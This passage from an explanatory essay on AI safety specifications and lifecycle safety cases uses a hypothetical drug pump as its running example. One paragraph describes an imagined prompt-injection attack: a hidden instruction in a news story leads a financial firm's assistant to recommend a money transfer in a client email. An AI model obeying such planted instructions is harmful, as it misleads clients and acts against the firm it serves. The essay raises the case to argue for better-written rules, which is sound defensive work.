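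### Better specifications and earlier safety cases

Two proposals from 2026 would make the reviewer's questions easier to answer. In *The Missing Layer*, Kumar and Jha (2026) argue that writing specifications for AI is not yet an engineering discipline. In the systems they examined, they found no shared vocabulary, no agreed design principles, no standard way to combine different teams' specifications, and no established practice for approving and recording changes.

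In an imagined example, a financial firm's AI assistant reads news and drafts emails to clients. An attacker publishes a news story containing a hidden instruction to recommend a money transfer, the assistant adds the recommendation to a draft, and a busy manager sends it. A simple rule would have prevented this by allowing material from the news service to inform a summary but not to lead to a recommendation that the client do something. The firm could have enforced this rule, but nobody had written it down.

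Kumar and Jha propose six principles for specifications:

- **Elicitability:** experts in the subject, such as doctors, can help to write them.
- **Composability:** different teams' specifications work together.
- **Conformity:** the same word means the same thing in each.
- **Adversary-awareness:** authors expect people to look for loopholes.
- **Traceability:** every blocked action leads back to a particular version of a rule.
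- **Governability:** someone has the authority to change the rules, and records each change.

From the pump's traceability and governability, the reviewer would learn who chose 10 mg and when, but not whether it was the right choice. Kumar and Jha are still developing their prototype, which does not yet meet all six principles, and they have not yet systematically surveyed the field to support their diagnosis of it.

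Feakins and colleagues want developers to identify hazards before they build a system, and to maintain its safety case from the start of development until the system goes out of use. They criticise safety cases for frontier AI that cover only whether a finished model is safe to deploy. Aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and testing a propeller against bird strikes is only one step in that process. A safety case written at the end may become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise to approve a decision already made.

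The pump company would then have begun by listing hazards such as overdose, underdose, a mix-up between patients and a power failure. The reviewer could see from this list that the proof covers only overdose. The designers might also have put a breathing monitor in the pump, which could do more for frail patients than a better proof of the 10 mg rule. The approach still depends on people thinking of the right hazards, which is harder to do for a general-purpose AI system than for a pump.

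### Rewriting the claim

The reviewer can now replace "mathematically proven never to harm a patient" with a sentence that has to specify the people and period covered, the proxy, the assumption about the model, and what the tests leave unknown. A hospital might well reject a pump described this way, but the company would know that it needs more reliable hardware and tests of the doses its own system chooses.

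> For an adult with healthy kidneys who uses this pump for up to 50 hours, the probability of receiving more than 10 mg of the drug in any hour is at most 5 per cent. This bound assumes that, in each hour, our world model has at most a 0.1 per cent chance of failing if it has not failed before. Doctors found no overdoses among 300 such adults whose nurses kept within the limit of 10 mg per hour, but we do not yet know how often the AI system's doses would cause an overdose.
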